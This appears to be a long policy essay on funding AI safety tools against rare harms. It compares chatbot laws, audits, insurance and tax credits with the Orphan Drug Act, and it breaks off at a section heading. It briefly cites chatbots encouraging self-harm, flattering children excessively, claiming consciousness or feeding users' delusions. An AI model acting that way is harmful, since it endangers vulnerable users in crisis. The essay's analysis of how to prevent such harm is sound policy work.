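A legal duty can apply before anyone is injured, so no one has to prove that a chatbot caused a breakdown. California has passed two laws that impose such duties, both for companion chatbots. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the definition of a companion chatbot probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, because it covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations.

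The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, a stricter law for children that replaces the parts of SB 243 specific to them. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and CalMatters (2026) publishes its text.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Users protected | All ages | Under 18 |
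| Start of main duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Duty towards suicidal users | Refer them to a crisis service | Refer them to a crisis service; if the danger is imminent, alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a helpline |
| Who can sue | Injured users | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages, plus penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones |
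| Outside audits | None | From 2029, every two years, for larger companies |

Companies can satisfy SB 243 cheaply. A company must have a protocol for preventing suicide content, publish details of it, and show a crisis referral to users who express suicidal thoughts. A crude keyword filter and a helpline number might be enough to comply. If a user sees the number and comes to harm anyway, the injury may not result from a violation of SB 243, though the user can still sue under other laws.

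From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referrals they made. Like the number of flags, this is a poor measure of safety. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which could create some demand for validated classifiers, but it doesn't define those methods. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version that required regular outside audits and published summaries of the findings, but the final law has neither.

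We don't yet know whether SB 243 has led companies to spend more. The yearly reports won't show this, because the law limits them to the number of referrals and a description of the company's protocols, which leaves out budgets and how many users called the helpline.

Adam's Law requires much more. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, flattering a child excessively or claiming to be conscious. That last rule addresses the most common delusion in the Human Line Project's reports, but only for children. Neither law has specific provisions on delusions in adults.

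Some provisions could create customers for tool makers. The risk assessment must cite the public test sets and research that the company consulted. A company that used only public tests must explain why it didn't do more. The company must also describe any outside experts who helped it develop new tests. Auditors will later report on the company's tests of its safeguards.

Prosecutors can seek a penalty for each affected child, apparently without having to prove that any child was injured. This suits rare harms well, because a company that negligently left out a required safeguard for 10,000 children could face a penalty of up to $50 million, even if only one of them had a crisis and no court could determine why.

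The audits start late, and until 2032 they exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Character.AI would have been far below that threshold. The exemption covers many of the small companies that most need an audit because they have little to lose in court.

Other states have passed similar laws. New York's law, which the state's attorney general enforces, has been in force since November 2025 and also requires a protocol for suicidal users. Colorado passed a chatbot law in 2026 that requires age estimation, according to Eichen and Leong. Technology companies are helping to write some of these rules, and *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that they have tried to word them to exempt some of their main products. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI negotiated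 over Adam's Law and then supported it. Its support may mean that the law is workable, or that OpenAI had already planned to do most of what the law requires.

### The White House audits

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026. In December they agreed to deadlines for carrying it out (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

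It is unclear whether the audits will cover injuries to users. The published commitments refer to "model safety" and "technical safety controls", which could cover how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user, or only cyberattacks and weapons. If each company sets its own standards, its auditor may check only whether it followed them. Such an audit would create demand for a crisis classifier only if the company had already promised to use one.

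Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out. Adam's Law bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company and bars the company from tying their pay to the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

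### How insurance could reward safer products

Suppose a company expects to pay injured users $50 million a year, and a $3 million tool would cut that by 10%. Without insurance, the company buys the tool because it saves $5 million in payments. If the company is fully insured at a fixed price, the tool saves it nothing, so it doesn't buy it. This loss of caution is called moral hazard.

An insurer can restore the incentive by lowering the premium by $5 million for companies that use the tool, or by refusing to cover companies that don't. It can also make the company pay part of each claim. If the company pays 40%, the tool saves it $2 million, which is less than the tool costs, so the insurer would also have to offer a discount. Trout adds that insurers sometimes inspect their customers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter regulation.

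Insurance can even make a company more careful. A company with $50 million in assets might face a 2% chance each year of a $500 million judgment. A safeguard that halves that chance would save the company only $500,000 a year on average, because it can't lose more than it has. If the law required $500 million of cover, the same safeguard would cut a fair premium by $5 million a year. But premiums reflect only the claims insurers pay, so if injured users recover a tenth of their losses, the premium will reflect only that tenth.

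Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer knows which precautions work, can check that the company takes them, and has a reason to make the effort. In some cases in Trout's review, insurers enforced safety codes and spread better technology. In others, they underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. A chatbot company's insurer might, for example, advise it not to search conversations for signs of harm, because the findings could help plaintiffs.

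Trout concludes that insurance adds least for small risks and for accidents that harm a product's own customers, because market pressure already encourages care there. But customers can't easily tell which chatbot is less likely to feed a delusion, so insurance may add more for some rare harms than Trout concludes. Trout's preferred policy, however, addresses catastrophes. It would require a few major AI developers to insure against them with a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. That insurer would have no rival to undercut it and would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. The developers could not insure themselves through subsidiaries instead.

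### Rare losses and new exclusions

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, but rare harms produce few claims. Suppose two companion apps have 100,000 users each, and one causes a serious injury every year while the other causes one every two years. By the sample-size formula used for trials, telling them apart reliably would take about 47 years of injury records. If only a quarter of injured users made a claim, it would take 188 years of claims. At a company with a billion users, enough injuries would occur within two days, but the claims might arrive years later, after the company had replaced the model. Insurers would therefore have to rely on audits and test scores, which companies can game.

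AI can also cause many losses at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system on a production line, which could let through thousands of defective items before anyone noticed. A chatbot update that makes the model too flattering could affect every user on the same day. An insurer can't rely on users who suffer no losses to offset those who do if the same update puts them all at risk.

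A record of AI losses is starting to form, but it consists largely of problems other than rare harms. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which companies that only use AI barely appear.

Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. Lyons explains that one of them removes cover for bodily injury "arising out of" any system that can produce text, images, audio, video or code. That exclusion could easily apply to a user's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that such exclusions are spreading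 through general and professional liability policies. The market has no common standard yet, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

When an exclusion removes a rich company's insurance cover, the company must pay for injuries itself, so it has more reason to prevent them. A start-up that loses its cover still can't lose more than its assets, and its victims lose the insurance money that might have paid them. A blanket exclusion also doesn't reward safety, because it applies equally to the safest and least safe chatbots.

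Insurance designed for AI could do better. Lyons points out that when insurers began to exclude hacking and data breaches from ordinary policies about twenty years ago, a large market for separate cyber insurance developed. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, specialises in AI risks. But a policy that compensates a business when its AI system makes mistakes gives an AI company no reason to protect users in crisis. To do that, a policy would have to cover claims from injured users and cost less for a safer chatbot.

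### Whether higher demand would be enough

If stronger liability and legal duties worked well, there might be no need to reward tool makers separately. The cost would fall on the companies whose products cause the harm, not on taxpayers. Those companies would also have a reason to adopt good methods that already exist, and their higher demand could fund the invention of new ones. The classifier in the earlier example cost $12 million to develop and had a one-in-three chance of success. If four buyers each paid $10 million a year for three years, expected revenue would be $40 million.

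The tool maker probably would not get that price. Each buyer could copy a working classifier for $3 million, so no buyer would pay more than that, however large its liability. Four buyers would then bring in $12 million if the tool worked, or $4 million on average, and the tool maker would still abandon the project.

An AI company might develop the classifier itself, but only if its own savings justified the risk. At a 50% share of the harm, one company would save $30 million over three years if the classifier worked. Allowing for the chance that it fails, the expected saving is $10 million, which is less than the $12 million cost. The expected saving for all four companies together is $40 million. Liability can therefore make a tool well worth funding for the industry as a whole but leave each company waiting for another to pay for it. A joint fund like ROOST would solve this if the companies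 could agree on how to split the cost. Fines under Adam's Law won't help pay for safety tools, because the money goes to the prosecutors' offices and a state law enforcement fund.

Strong liability may also lead companies to turn vulnerable people away. Suppose that 10,000 suicidal users bring a company $1 million a year in profit, but it expects to pay $10 million for handling one of them badly. The company would do better financially to exclude all 10,000, even if its chatbot would have persuaded 20 others to seek help, because it earns nothing extra for helping them.

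Adam's Law makes excluding users especially attractive to companies. A company that bars children has to check users' ages and publish how it does so, but avoids nearly all the other duties. Forlini reports that Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated its way out of the law on that basis. Keeping children off a dangerous chatbot protects them unless they move to a worse one. Excluding adults in crisis is harder to defend, because some of them, like the woman in NPR's report, have told nobody else about it.

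Companies may also avoid learning about harm. Adam's Law requires a company to alert a parent or connect the child to a helpline once it "determines" that a child is in imminent danger. The company must then keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would help both researchers and plaintiffs. A company that monitors carefully will make more of these determinations, and so create more evidence against itself, than one that barely looks. A legislature could remove this advantage of weak monitoring by requiring a minimum standard of detection and independent testing.

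## What the Orphan Drug Act achieved and where it failed

Drug makers faced a shortage of paying customers long before the makers of AI safety tools did. From 1962, American law required them to prove that a new drug worked, which made drugs more expensive to develop. *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases* (Alonso Ruiz, Large and colleagues, 2023) describes how companies then gave up on treatments that too few patients would buy, which became known as orphan drugs. Only ten drugs for rare diseases reached the US market in the decade before 1983, when Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act. Japan and the European Union later imitated the law.

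### What the act offers

A drug qualifies if it treats a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the US. The company applies to the FDA for an "orphan designation", often years before the drug is ready, and must show some evidence that the drug might work. The act and later amendments then offer:

- a tax credit for the cost of clinical trials, originally 50% and now 25%
- a waiver of the FDA's application fee, which may exceed $3 million according to *Special FDA designations for drug development*
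- grants for some research
- seven years of market exclusivity if the FDA approves the drug.

The first three are push funding, because they pay for effort whether or not the drug succeeds. Exclusivity is pull funding, because it has value only if the drug works and people buy it.

Exclusivity starts when the FDA approves a drug, whereas a US patent normally lasts 20 years from the application, and a company may spend much of that time testing the drug. Exclusivity also covers old compounds that nobody can patent any more. The FDA enforces it by refusing to approve a rival's version, so the company doesn't have to sue. A rival can still sell a different drug for the same disease, or a version of the same drug that is clinically superior.

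The Act's seven years of exclusivity add little when a drug has a strong patent that lasts longer. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which exclusivity outlasted every patent for 50% of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, but only 18% of those approved from 2005 to 2014. Some of the later patents may be weak, in which case exclusivity matters more than the 18% suggests.

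Patents and exclusivity don't increase the number of patients, so a drug for a small market needs a high price. Suppose a drug costs $200 million to develop, and the company has to recover that in seven years. With a million patients, it needs to earn about $29 a year from each, on top of the cost of making the drug. With 500 patients, it needs about $57,000 a year from each. If half of the $200 million went on clinical trials, a 25% tax credit would lower the $57,000 to $50,000, and the original 50% credit would lower it to about $43,000.

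### Evidence that the act caused new research

The FDA approved 274 orphan drugs from 2006 to 2015, compared with ten in the decade before the act. In *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*, Fermaglich and Miller (2023), who work at the FDA, counted 6,340 orphan drug designations by the end of 2022. Of these, 882 had led to at least one approval, covering 392 diseases. These counts don't show how many of the drugs would have been developed without the act.

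*Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) compared 1,023 rare diseases with 148 that were uncommon but affected more than 200,000 Americans. Drugs for the second group did not qualify for the act's incentives, but their makers worked in the same economy and with much of the same science. Yin used industry publications to count the new clinical trials for each disease from 1981 to 1994. The list of diseases dates from around the time of the act, so it leaves out any categories that companies later created to qualify.

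| New clinical trials | 1981–1983 | 1984–1986 | 1992–1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 34 | 142 | 277 |
| Uncommon diseases that did not qualify | 58 | 81 | 254 |

Yin treats 1984 as the act's effective start because Congress introduced the limit of 200,000 patients that year. Compared with trials for other diseases, trials for rare diseases increased by an extra 182% in the first three years and an extra 68% over the whole period to 1994. The early surge suggests that companies first tested drugs they had already discovered and shelved.

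The effect then faded for diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients but lasted for the more common ones. The published version of the study, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008), draws the same contrast. The contrast is tentative because only nine diseases in the 2006 version had between 100,000 and 200,000 patients, and the statistical tests could not rule out that the effect was the same for both groups.

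The 68% estimate may be too high. Trials for rare diseases were already growing faster in percentage terms before 1984, from 7 to 16 a year, while trials for the comparison diseases grew from 15 to 24. If the act drew companies away from the comparison diseases, some of the apparent increase was research that shifted from them to rare diseases.

A second test supports the same conclusion, though. Six diseases, including AIDS, grew past 200,000 patients during the study period and lost their eligibility. New trials for them then fell by about 30% relative to trials for similar diseases.

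Neither test can separate the effect of the tax credit from that of exclusivity, because diseases gained or lost both together. Congress provided a partial test in 2017, when it halved the credit. The Treasury had expected the credit's annual cost to rise from $2.3 billion in 2017 to $15.3 billion in 2027, according to BioCentury's *Tax reform bill cuts Orphan tax credit* (2017). Supporters of the credit relied on a 2015 analysis that, according to the pharmaceutical trade magazine MM+M, predicted a third fewer new treatments if Congress abolished the credit. Drug developers and scholars interviewed for BioCentury's *Not so bad* expected the halving to matter little, since companies could still charge high prices.

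*The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction* (Yang, 2022), a student thesis with a comparison group, links the cut to fewer drugs in development. But applications did not collapse. The FDA had granted more than 7,500 designations by late January 2026, according to AJMC's *Is Rare Disease Policy a Stress Test of US Health Care?* (2026), which implies an average of at least 375 a year since the end of 2022. That is below the record of 476 in 2017 but above the roughly 330 in 2016.

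European officials have tried to estimate directly how many drugs their incentives led to. The EU has offered ten years of exclusivity since 2000, but only some member states add a tax credit. The European Commission's *Joint evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 1901/2006* (2020) attributed only 18 to 24 new medicines to the scheme. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the EU had authorised 142 orphan medicines by then, of which 131 were still on sale. The scheme therefore accounted for roughly one in six of them.

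The American act probably caused a larger share. It came 17 years earlier, and by 2000 any company that developed a drug for the US market could also sell it in Europe, with or without European incentives. The Commission also found that some medicines reached patients earlier than they otherwise would have.

### Genetics, insurance and pricing

Yin's data end in 1994, so they can't explain the much larger growth since then. The FDA granted fewer than 100 designations a year until 2003, when scientists completed the Human Genome Project. By 2017 it was granting several hundred a year, though the act's main incentives had hardly changed. Better genetics probably drove much of the increase, but the incentives may also have achieved more once there were more promising drugs to test.

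Genetic tests let companies identify the patients most likely to respond to a drug, which makes trials smaller and less likely to fail. From 2009 to 2015, 16% of orphan approvals were for patient groups defined by biological markers.

Insurance also improved when the Affordable Care Act of 2010 stopped American insurers from charging sick people more and from capping yearly or lifetime benefits. Both changes matter most to patients whose drugs are very expensive.

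Companies have also learned how much insurers will pay. Kalydeco treats cystic fibrosis patients who have a particular mutation. They make up 4% to 5% of the 30,000 American patients, or at most 1,500 people. The drug earned its maker, Vertex, $700 million in 2016, including sales abroad. Congress had originally reasoned that a drug for so few people could not pay for itself.

Bagley and colleagues conclude that the market alone would now support many orphan drugs, though they accept that there would be fewer without the act. Nobody has managed to measure how much of the growth since the 1990s is due to each cause. The best causal estimates therefore cover the act's first decade, when it seems to have made a substantial difference, and we can learn little from them about what the same incentives add today.

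### Common diseases cut into rare ones

A company whose drug treats 300,000 people can't get the tax credit, but it may qualify if it seeks approval for only the 150,000 with the most severe form of the disease. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for any condition, so the company can still sell to the other 150,000. Critics call this "salami slicing", and Yin calls it "balkanization". For example, the FDA designated Spheramine as an orphan drug for late-stage Parkinson's disease, although Parkinson's as a whole is not rare.

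Companies can't advertise unapproved uses. For a very common disease, the lost advertising costs more than the credit is worth, so slicing pays best for diseases just above the limit. Yin found this pattern in the data. After the act, trials for slices of diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients increased by an extra 462% compared with slices of more common diseases. When the six growing diseases passed the limit, trials for the diseases as a whole fell, but trials for qualifying slices of them nearly quadrupled.

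Yin estimates that at least 25% of the trials the act generated were for subtypes of more common diseases, which companies had defined narrowly to qualify for the subsidy. At least 10% of all the trials would have happened anyway under a broader label, so subsidizing them was a waste. The other 15% were new research, but into drugs whose markets were too large to need a subsidy.

Some slices reflect real biology. About 5% of cases of the most common type of lung cancer involve a change in the ALK gene. According to *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases*, the FDA has approved three drugs for these patients, all with orphan designations. A drug that targets this change isn't expected to help the other 95%, so its market really is smaller. Yin roughly estimates that 60 of the first 240 orphan drugs resulted from artificial slicing and another 60 were real improvements in targeting. Since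 2013 the FDA has asked companies to state whether the disease their drug treats is part of a larger one, but Alonso Ruiz and colleagues found no study of whether that has helped.

### Orphan drugs that became blockbusters

The cancer drug Glivec (Gleevec in the US) was first marketed for a rare form of leukaemia and has since been approved for seven orphan uses. Its total revenue had passed €43 billion by 2019, according to Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, and ten other orphan drugs had each earned more than €10 billion. In 2010, 43 drugs with an orphan designation had annual sales above $1 billion, and 18 of them were approved only for rare diseases.

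Doctors can also prescribe a drug for conditions it wasn't approved to treat, so a drug approved for a rare disease can end up with a large market. The FDA first approved the lidocaine patch for a rare type of nerve pain after shingles, but one study found that 82% of its use was for something else.

A company has to decide whether to invest in a drug before it knows how well the drug will sell, so high sales don't prove that it never needed the incentive. Only 14% of designations have led to an approval so far, and revenue from the successes must also pay for the failures. A rule that took the reward away from every successful drug would make investing less attractive. Industry groups such as the National Pharmaceutical Council warn that changes to the act could discourage useful research. Alonso Ruiz and colleagues cite some evidence that this could happen, as designations and approvals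 dipped in the 1990s around the time Congress was considering amendments.

Governments can recover money from the biggest successes without abolishing the incentive. Japan charges a 1% sales tax on orphan drugs whose yearly profits exceed 100 million yen, until the company has repaid its government subsidies. In 1990 Congress passed an amendment that would have ended exclusivity once a disease's patients exceeded the 200,000 limit, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it.

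Companies can also do the reverse and add rare uses to a drug that already sells well. Of the 489 orphan drugs approved by the end of 2017, 68 had first won approval for a common disease. Bagley and colleagues examined one of them, the arthritis drug Humira, using a large insurer's records. If the extra trials produced useful information, more patients with the rare disease should have received the drug after the approval. For two childhood diseases, spending barely changed, possibly because doctors were already prescribing Humira for them, which suggests that those trials were wasteful. For a painful skin disease called hidradenitis suppurativa, spending rose from $1.75 million to more than $10 million in a year, which suggests that the trials for that disease were useful.

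### High prices

In 2015 the median orphan drug in the US cost nearly $100,000 a year, almost 20 times as much as the median drug for other diseases. Orphan drugs' share of spending on brand-name drugs rose from 7.3% between 1995 and 2005 to 20.6% between 2006 and 2016, according to an insurer's records that Bagley and colleagues used.

The act is only partly responsible, because most of these drugs also have patents. Competition is often weak even after all legal protection has expired. Only 27% of the orphan drugs that Bagley and colleagues studied faced a generic rival, compared with 50% of other drugs. A generic company that enters a market of 1,000 patients knows the original maker can respond by cutting its price, which may leave too little profit for either.

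The effect of exclusivity is clearest for old drugs without patents. Doctors had used amifampridine for about 30 years to treat two rare diseases that weaken the muscles. Two companies then put it through formal trials, won orphan approval in the EU and raised the annual price per patient from $1,600 to $60,000. That adds $58 million a year for every 1,000 patients.

Defenders say a drug's price should reflect its value to patients and give investors a return that covers future research as well as past costs. Doctors can also learn more about doses and side effects from formal trials. But those trials would have to be very valuable to justify the price increase for amifampridine. A government that wanted the information could have paid for the trials directly, without a price increase.

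### Research that clusters in cancer

Cancer accounts for 38% of orphan designations and the same share of first approvals, according to Fermaglich and Miller. Companies have obtained 185 designations for pancreatic cancer, while 442 other diseases have one each.

The design of the incentives may have contributed. Gamba, Magazzini and Pertile (2020), in *R&D and market size*, model a company that invests *I* in a drug for a disease with *n* patients. In slightly simplified form, its expected profit is

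*p*(*I*) × *M* × *n* × (1 + *z*) − *I* + *γ* × *p*(*I*) × *I*

Here *p*(*I*) is the chance of obtaining a designation, and *M* is the expected net revenue per patient after designation. Exclusivity raises revenue by a proportion *z*, and the tax credit refunds a share *γ* of the investment if the drug obtains a designation.

The value of exclusivity depends on *n*. If it raises revenue by 20%, it adds $100 million for a drug that would otherwise earn $500 million, but only $2 million for one that would earn $10 million. The credit is worth more when companies invest more, which they tend to do in larger markets. Gamba and colleagues show that both incentives do more to attract a first investment for less rare diseases than for the rarest.

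In their data, the yearly gap in designations between the most and least common rare diseases was 5.6 times as large after 2008 as in the act's first decade. They recommend relying more on push funding, or offering larger incentives for rarer diseases.

Fermaglich and Miller give a different explanation. They point out that cancer biology has advanced quickly, partly because the government has spent heavily on it, so companies have more promising targets to pursue. If they are right, research grants would help the other diseases more than larger rewards would. Both explanations may be partly right.

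### Diseases that still have no treatment

Researchers have described 7,000 to 10,000 rare diseases, so the 392 with an approved orphan drug make up about 4% to 6% of them. Citeline, a company that tracks drug development, still put the share at just over 5% in 2026. In Yin's study, only 226 of the 1,023 rare diseases had at least one new trial in the 11 years after the act took effect.

The drug in the earlier example shows why. If only 50 people have the disease, the company must earn about $571,000 a year from each of them. A 25% credit reduces that to $500,000. If insurers will pay at most $300,000, the credit doesn't change the company's decision. Exclusivity doesn't change it either, because no rival would have wanted the market.

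The share of patients with a treatment may be much higher than 5%, since companies choose the more common diseases first. Fermaglich and Miller list this as a question for future research. But an approved drug doesn't always cure or slow the disease, so some patients with a treatment still greatly need a better one.

According to Medical Xpress (2023), the share of new drugs for orphan uses grew from 5% in the late 1980s to 43% in 2023, and some critics worry that companies are neglecting common diseases such as Alzheimer's. Fermaglich and Miller reply that rare diseases need more research because so many still lack a drug. That is true of the untreated diseases, but it is a weak argument for giving the 186th drug for pancreatic cancer the same subsidy as the first drug for another disease.

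### How wide an exclusive right should be

The act originally barred the FDA from approving "the same drug for the same disease or condition" for seven years. The FDA interpreted this narrowly. If it had approved a drug for adults with a disease, it considered itself free to approve another company's version for children.

Catalyst Pharmaceuticals held the exclusive right to sell amifampridine for adults with Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome, one of the two muscle diseases mentioned above. When the FDA approved another company's version for children, Catalyst sued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Orphan Drug Act and Catalyst Pharmaceuticals, Inc., v. Becerra*, the FDA argued that the Act's wording was ambiguous and that the court should defer to the agency's regulations. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2021, ruling that "disease" meant the whole disease, and cancelled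 the approval for children.

The FDA complied in that case but announced in 2023 that it would otherwise keep its own interpretation. A court rejected the narrow reading again in 2025, in a case involving the drug maker Neurelis, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Congress settled the matter on 3 February 2026. According to the law firm WSGR, exclusivity now covers only the "same approved use or indication" within the disease, and the change also applies to drugs the FDA approved earlier.

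A broad exclusive right is worth more to the first company, but it can keep a drug from patients whom that company never studied. Suppose a disease affects 900 adults and 100 children, and the first company tests its drug only in adults. Under the court's interpretation, no other company could sell the drug for children for seven years, so other companies would have little reason to test it in them. The first company might not test it in children either if doctors were already prescribing them the adult version.

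A narrow right gives a second company a reason to run the children's trial. But once its version is on the market, doctors can prescribe it to adults too, especially if it is cheaper. If a third of the adults switched, the first company would lose 300 patients, three times the number of children with the disease. Companies that foresee this will be less willing to pay for the first trial.

The breadth of the exclusivity also affects slicing. Each newly approved use can earn its own seven years, and Alonso Ruiz and colleagues report that seven drugs have accumulated at least 20 years of exclusivity by adding uses. Under the narrow rule, rivals can still enter the market for the oldest use once its seven years end. Under the court's rule, a late approval for a small group of patients might have kept rivals out of the market for the whole disease for another seven years.

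### What the success depended on

The act's rewards are valuable mainly because nobody can legally sell a new drug in the US without the FDA's approval. This requirement lets the government grant exclusivity without paying for it directly, and a company has to produce evidence before it can earn anything from that exclusivity. The evidence is often thinner than for other drugs, because trials of orphan drugs enrol about a third as many patients on average and more often rely on surrogate measures, but the FDA still examines it.

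Companies also need to know in advance whether they will qualify. In 1983 the act required them to show that they could not expect to recover their costs from US sales. Few companies responded, and many people blamed the difficulty of proving that a drug would be unprofitable. A test based on the number of patients was much easier to meet with evidence, and it kept companies' financial records out of the application. The drawback is that a drug for 1,500 people counts as an orphan even if it earns $700 million a year.

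Exclusivity also relied on insurers that would pay almost any price. Patients with a rare disease often have only one effective drug and a well-organised charity to campaign for them, so an insurer that refuses to pay attracts a lot of bad publicity. Refusing also saves little of the insurer's total budget, because there are so few patients.

The tax credit works best for companies that owe tax. A start-up without profits can save the credit for later years, but that doesn't help it pay for a trial now. It may have to sell the drug or itself to a larger company, or persuade investors that the drug will succeed. Orphan designation seems to help with investors. One study that Alonso Ruiz and colleagues reviewed found that share prices rose by an average of 3.4% after a company announced a designation.

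Finally, there were drugs ready to test. The quick response after 1984 came largely from compounds that companies had already found, and many later breakthroughs began in publicly funded university laboratories. The act's grants supported clinical research on some of the less commercial drugs, and 33 products that received them had reached the market by January 2003.

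## Exclusivity and tax credits for AI safety tools

The FDA can protect a drug maker from direct rivals for seven years by refusing to approve anyone else's version of the drug. No agency can protect the maker of a new crisis classifier this way, because AI companies can install one without anyone's approval. Tax credits don't depend on an approval process, so they are easier to apply to AI, and two American proposals would use them to encourage AI safety research.

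### Exclusivity without a gatekeeper

To create an exclusive right for safety tools, a legislature would have to forbid AI companies from using tools that compete with the protected one, and decide which tools count as the same. For most drugs, the FDA can compare active ingredients. But a rival could train a second classifier on different conversations and produce different software that flags the same users. A right that covered only the original software would therefore be easy to get around. If it covered every tool that detects suicidal intent, it would block better classifiers too. An exception for superior tools, like the one for clinically superior drugs, would be hard to use, because showing that one classifier prevents more injuries than another could take a trial with millions of users.

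Exclusivity also does little on its own, because it doesn't make buyers want a tool, but it could make stronger liability much more effective. In the earlier example, four AI companies would together pay only $4 million on average for the classifier, because each could copy it for $3 million. If each company pays for a tenth of the harm, a ban on copying raises the average to $8 million, still less than the $12 million cost of development. If each paid for half, the ban would raise the average from $4 million to $40 million.

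An exclusive right may keep a working protection from reaching everyone. Chatbot users can't get another chatbot's safeguard without switching, whereas patients can get a drug with only one maker from any pharmacy. Suppose one of six AI companies owned the right and kept the classifier to itself to attract customers. If the classifier could have prevented $20 million of harm a year at each of the other five, their users would suffer $700 million of preventable harm over seven years. An outside tool maker would rather sell to all six, though its most profitable price might be too high for a small companion app.

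A government could create the missing gatekeeper by requiring every AI company to use an approved classifier. But if it approved only one, a flaw in that classifier would affect the users of every AI product.

### Patents with compulsory licences

Inventors can already obtain patents and enforce them in court. Arbel would add a compulsory licence, which would require the owner of a patent on a safety invention to let everyone use it for a modest royalty, on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" terms. Owners of patents on technical standards, such as those for mobile phones, often accept the same condition. The inventor would earn royalties from every company that used the invention, and no company could keep it from a rival's users.

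Whether a modest royalty is enough depends on how long the invention stays useful. With a one-in-three chance of success, the tool maker needs $36 million from a classifier that works. The classifier saves $2 million a year for a company that pays for a tenth of the harm. If six such companies use it for ten years, each must pay about $1 million a year at 10% interest, half of what it saves. If the classifier is out of date after three years, each must pay about $2.4 million a year, which is more than it saves. Three years may be the more realistic assumption because AI companies replace their models so quickly.

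A patent covers a particular method, not every way of doing the job, so a company also won't pay more than it would cost to develop a different method. If each company could do that for $3 million, six buyers would pay at most $18 million for a classifier that works, or $6 million on average when failed attempts are included. American courts often reject software patents that they regard as claiming abstract ideas, and a tool maker can't easily find out whether an AI company is using its method on private servers.

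AI companies do not have to patent their inventions, and a patent would require them to publish the method. If a better method attracts customers, keeping it secret may be worth more than a modest royalty. Compulsory licensing would therefore work best for methods that bring little commercial advantage, because even a small royalty is then a gain. Many safeguards against rare harms probably fit this description.

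### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal

*Racing to Safety* (2026), by the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes broad use of the tax system to encourage AI safety research. They argue that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe, because the companies keep the rewards while society bears the worst risks. They also think conventional regulation is largely unavailable because politicians fear it would hold back only American firms in a race with China. Tax incentives could make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable.

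The proposal has three parts:

- **A research credit.** A company that does safety research pays less tax. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft, lists the kinds of spending that would qualify. They include research on making systems behave as intended, tests of resistance to attack, work on explaining a system's decisions, and staff training.
- **Incentives for buyers.** People and businesses pay less tax if they buy AI products that meet a safety standard. Arbel gives the example of a 10% credit on each token, the unit of text by which AI companies often charge. The draft suggested using standards from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
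- **Recapture.** A developer whose system proves unsafe has to repay its tax benefits, and the money funds public safety projects.

According to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), the draft also included escalating tax penalties, which Narotzki describes as surcharges for preventable risks. The published article's abstract mentions only recapture, which can't cost a company more than the benefits it received. A company that claimed $10 million in credits would repay $10 million even if its product caused $500 million of harm, and one that never claimed a credit would repay nothing.

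Recapture also needs a definition of "unsafe" that works for rare harms. A chatbot with a billion users will be involved in some tragedies however careful its maker is. If a single death triggered repayment, every large company would have to repay, so the threat of repayment would no longer give them a reason to be careful. Repayment would have to depend on the rate of failures, which someone outside the company would need to verify.

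The buyers' credit would mainly influence businesses. A firm that spends $1 million a year on AI services would save $100,000 by choosing a certified product, but someone who uses a free chatbot would save nothing. Users of free chatbots might still benefit if the same model served both groups and certification covered how it responds to people in crisis.

Arbel's precedent is the American tax credits for energy-efficient products, which also led foreign manufacturers to redesign what they sold in the US. But in 2025 Congress ended many energy credits ahead of schedule, including those for clean vehicles (Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues, 2025, *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*). A company that planned years of safety work around a tax credit would run the risk of Congress ending that credit early too.

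### The 25% credit proposed in 2025

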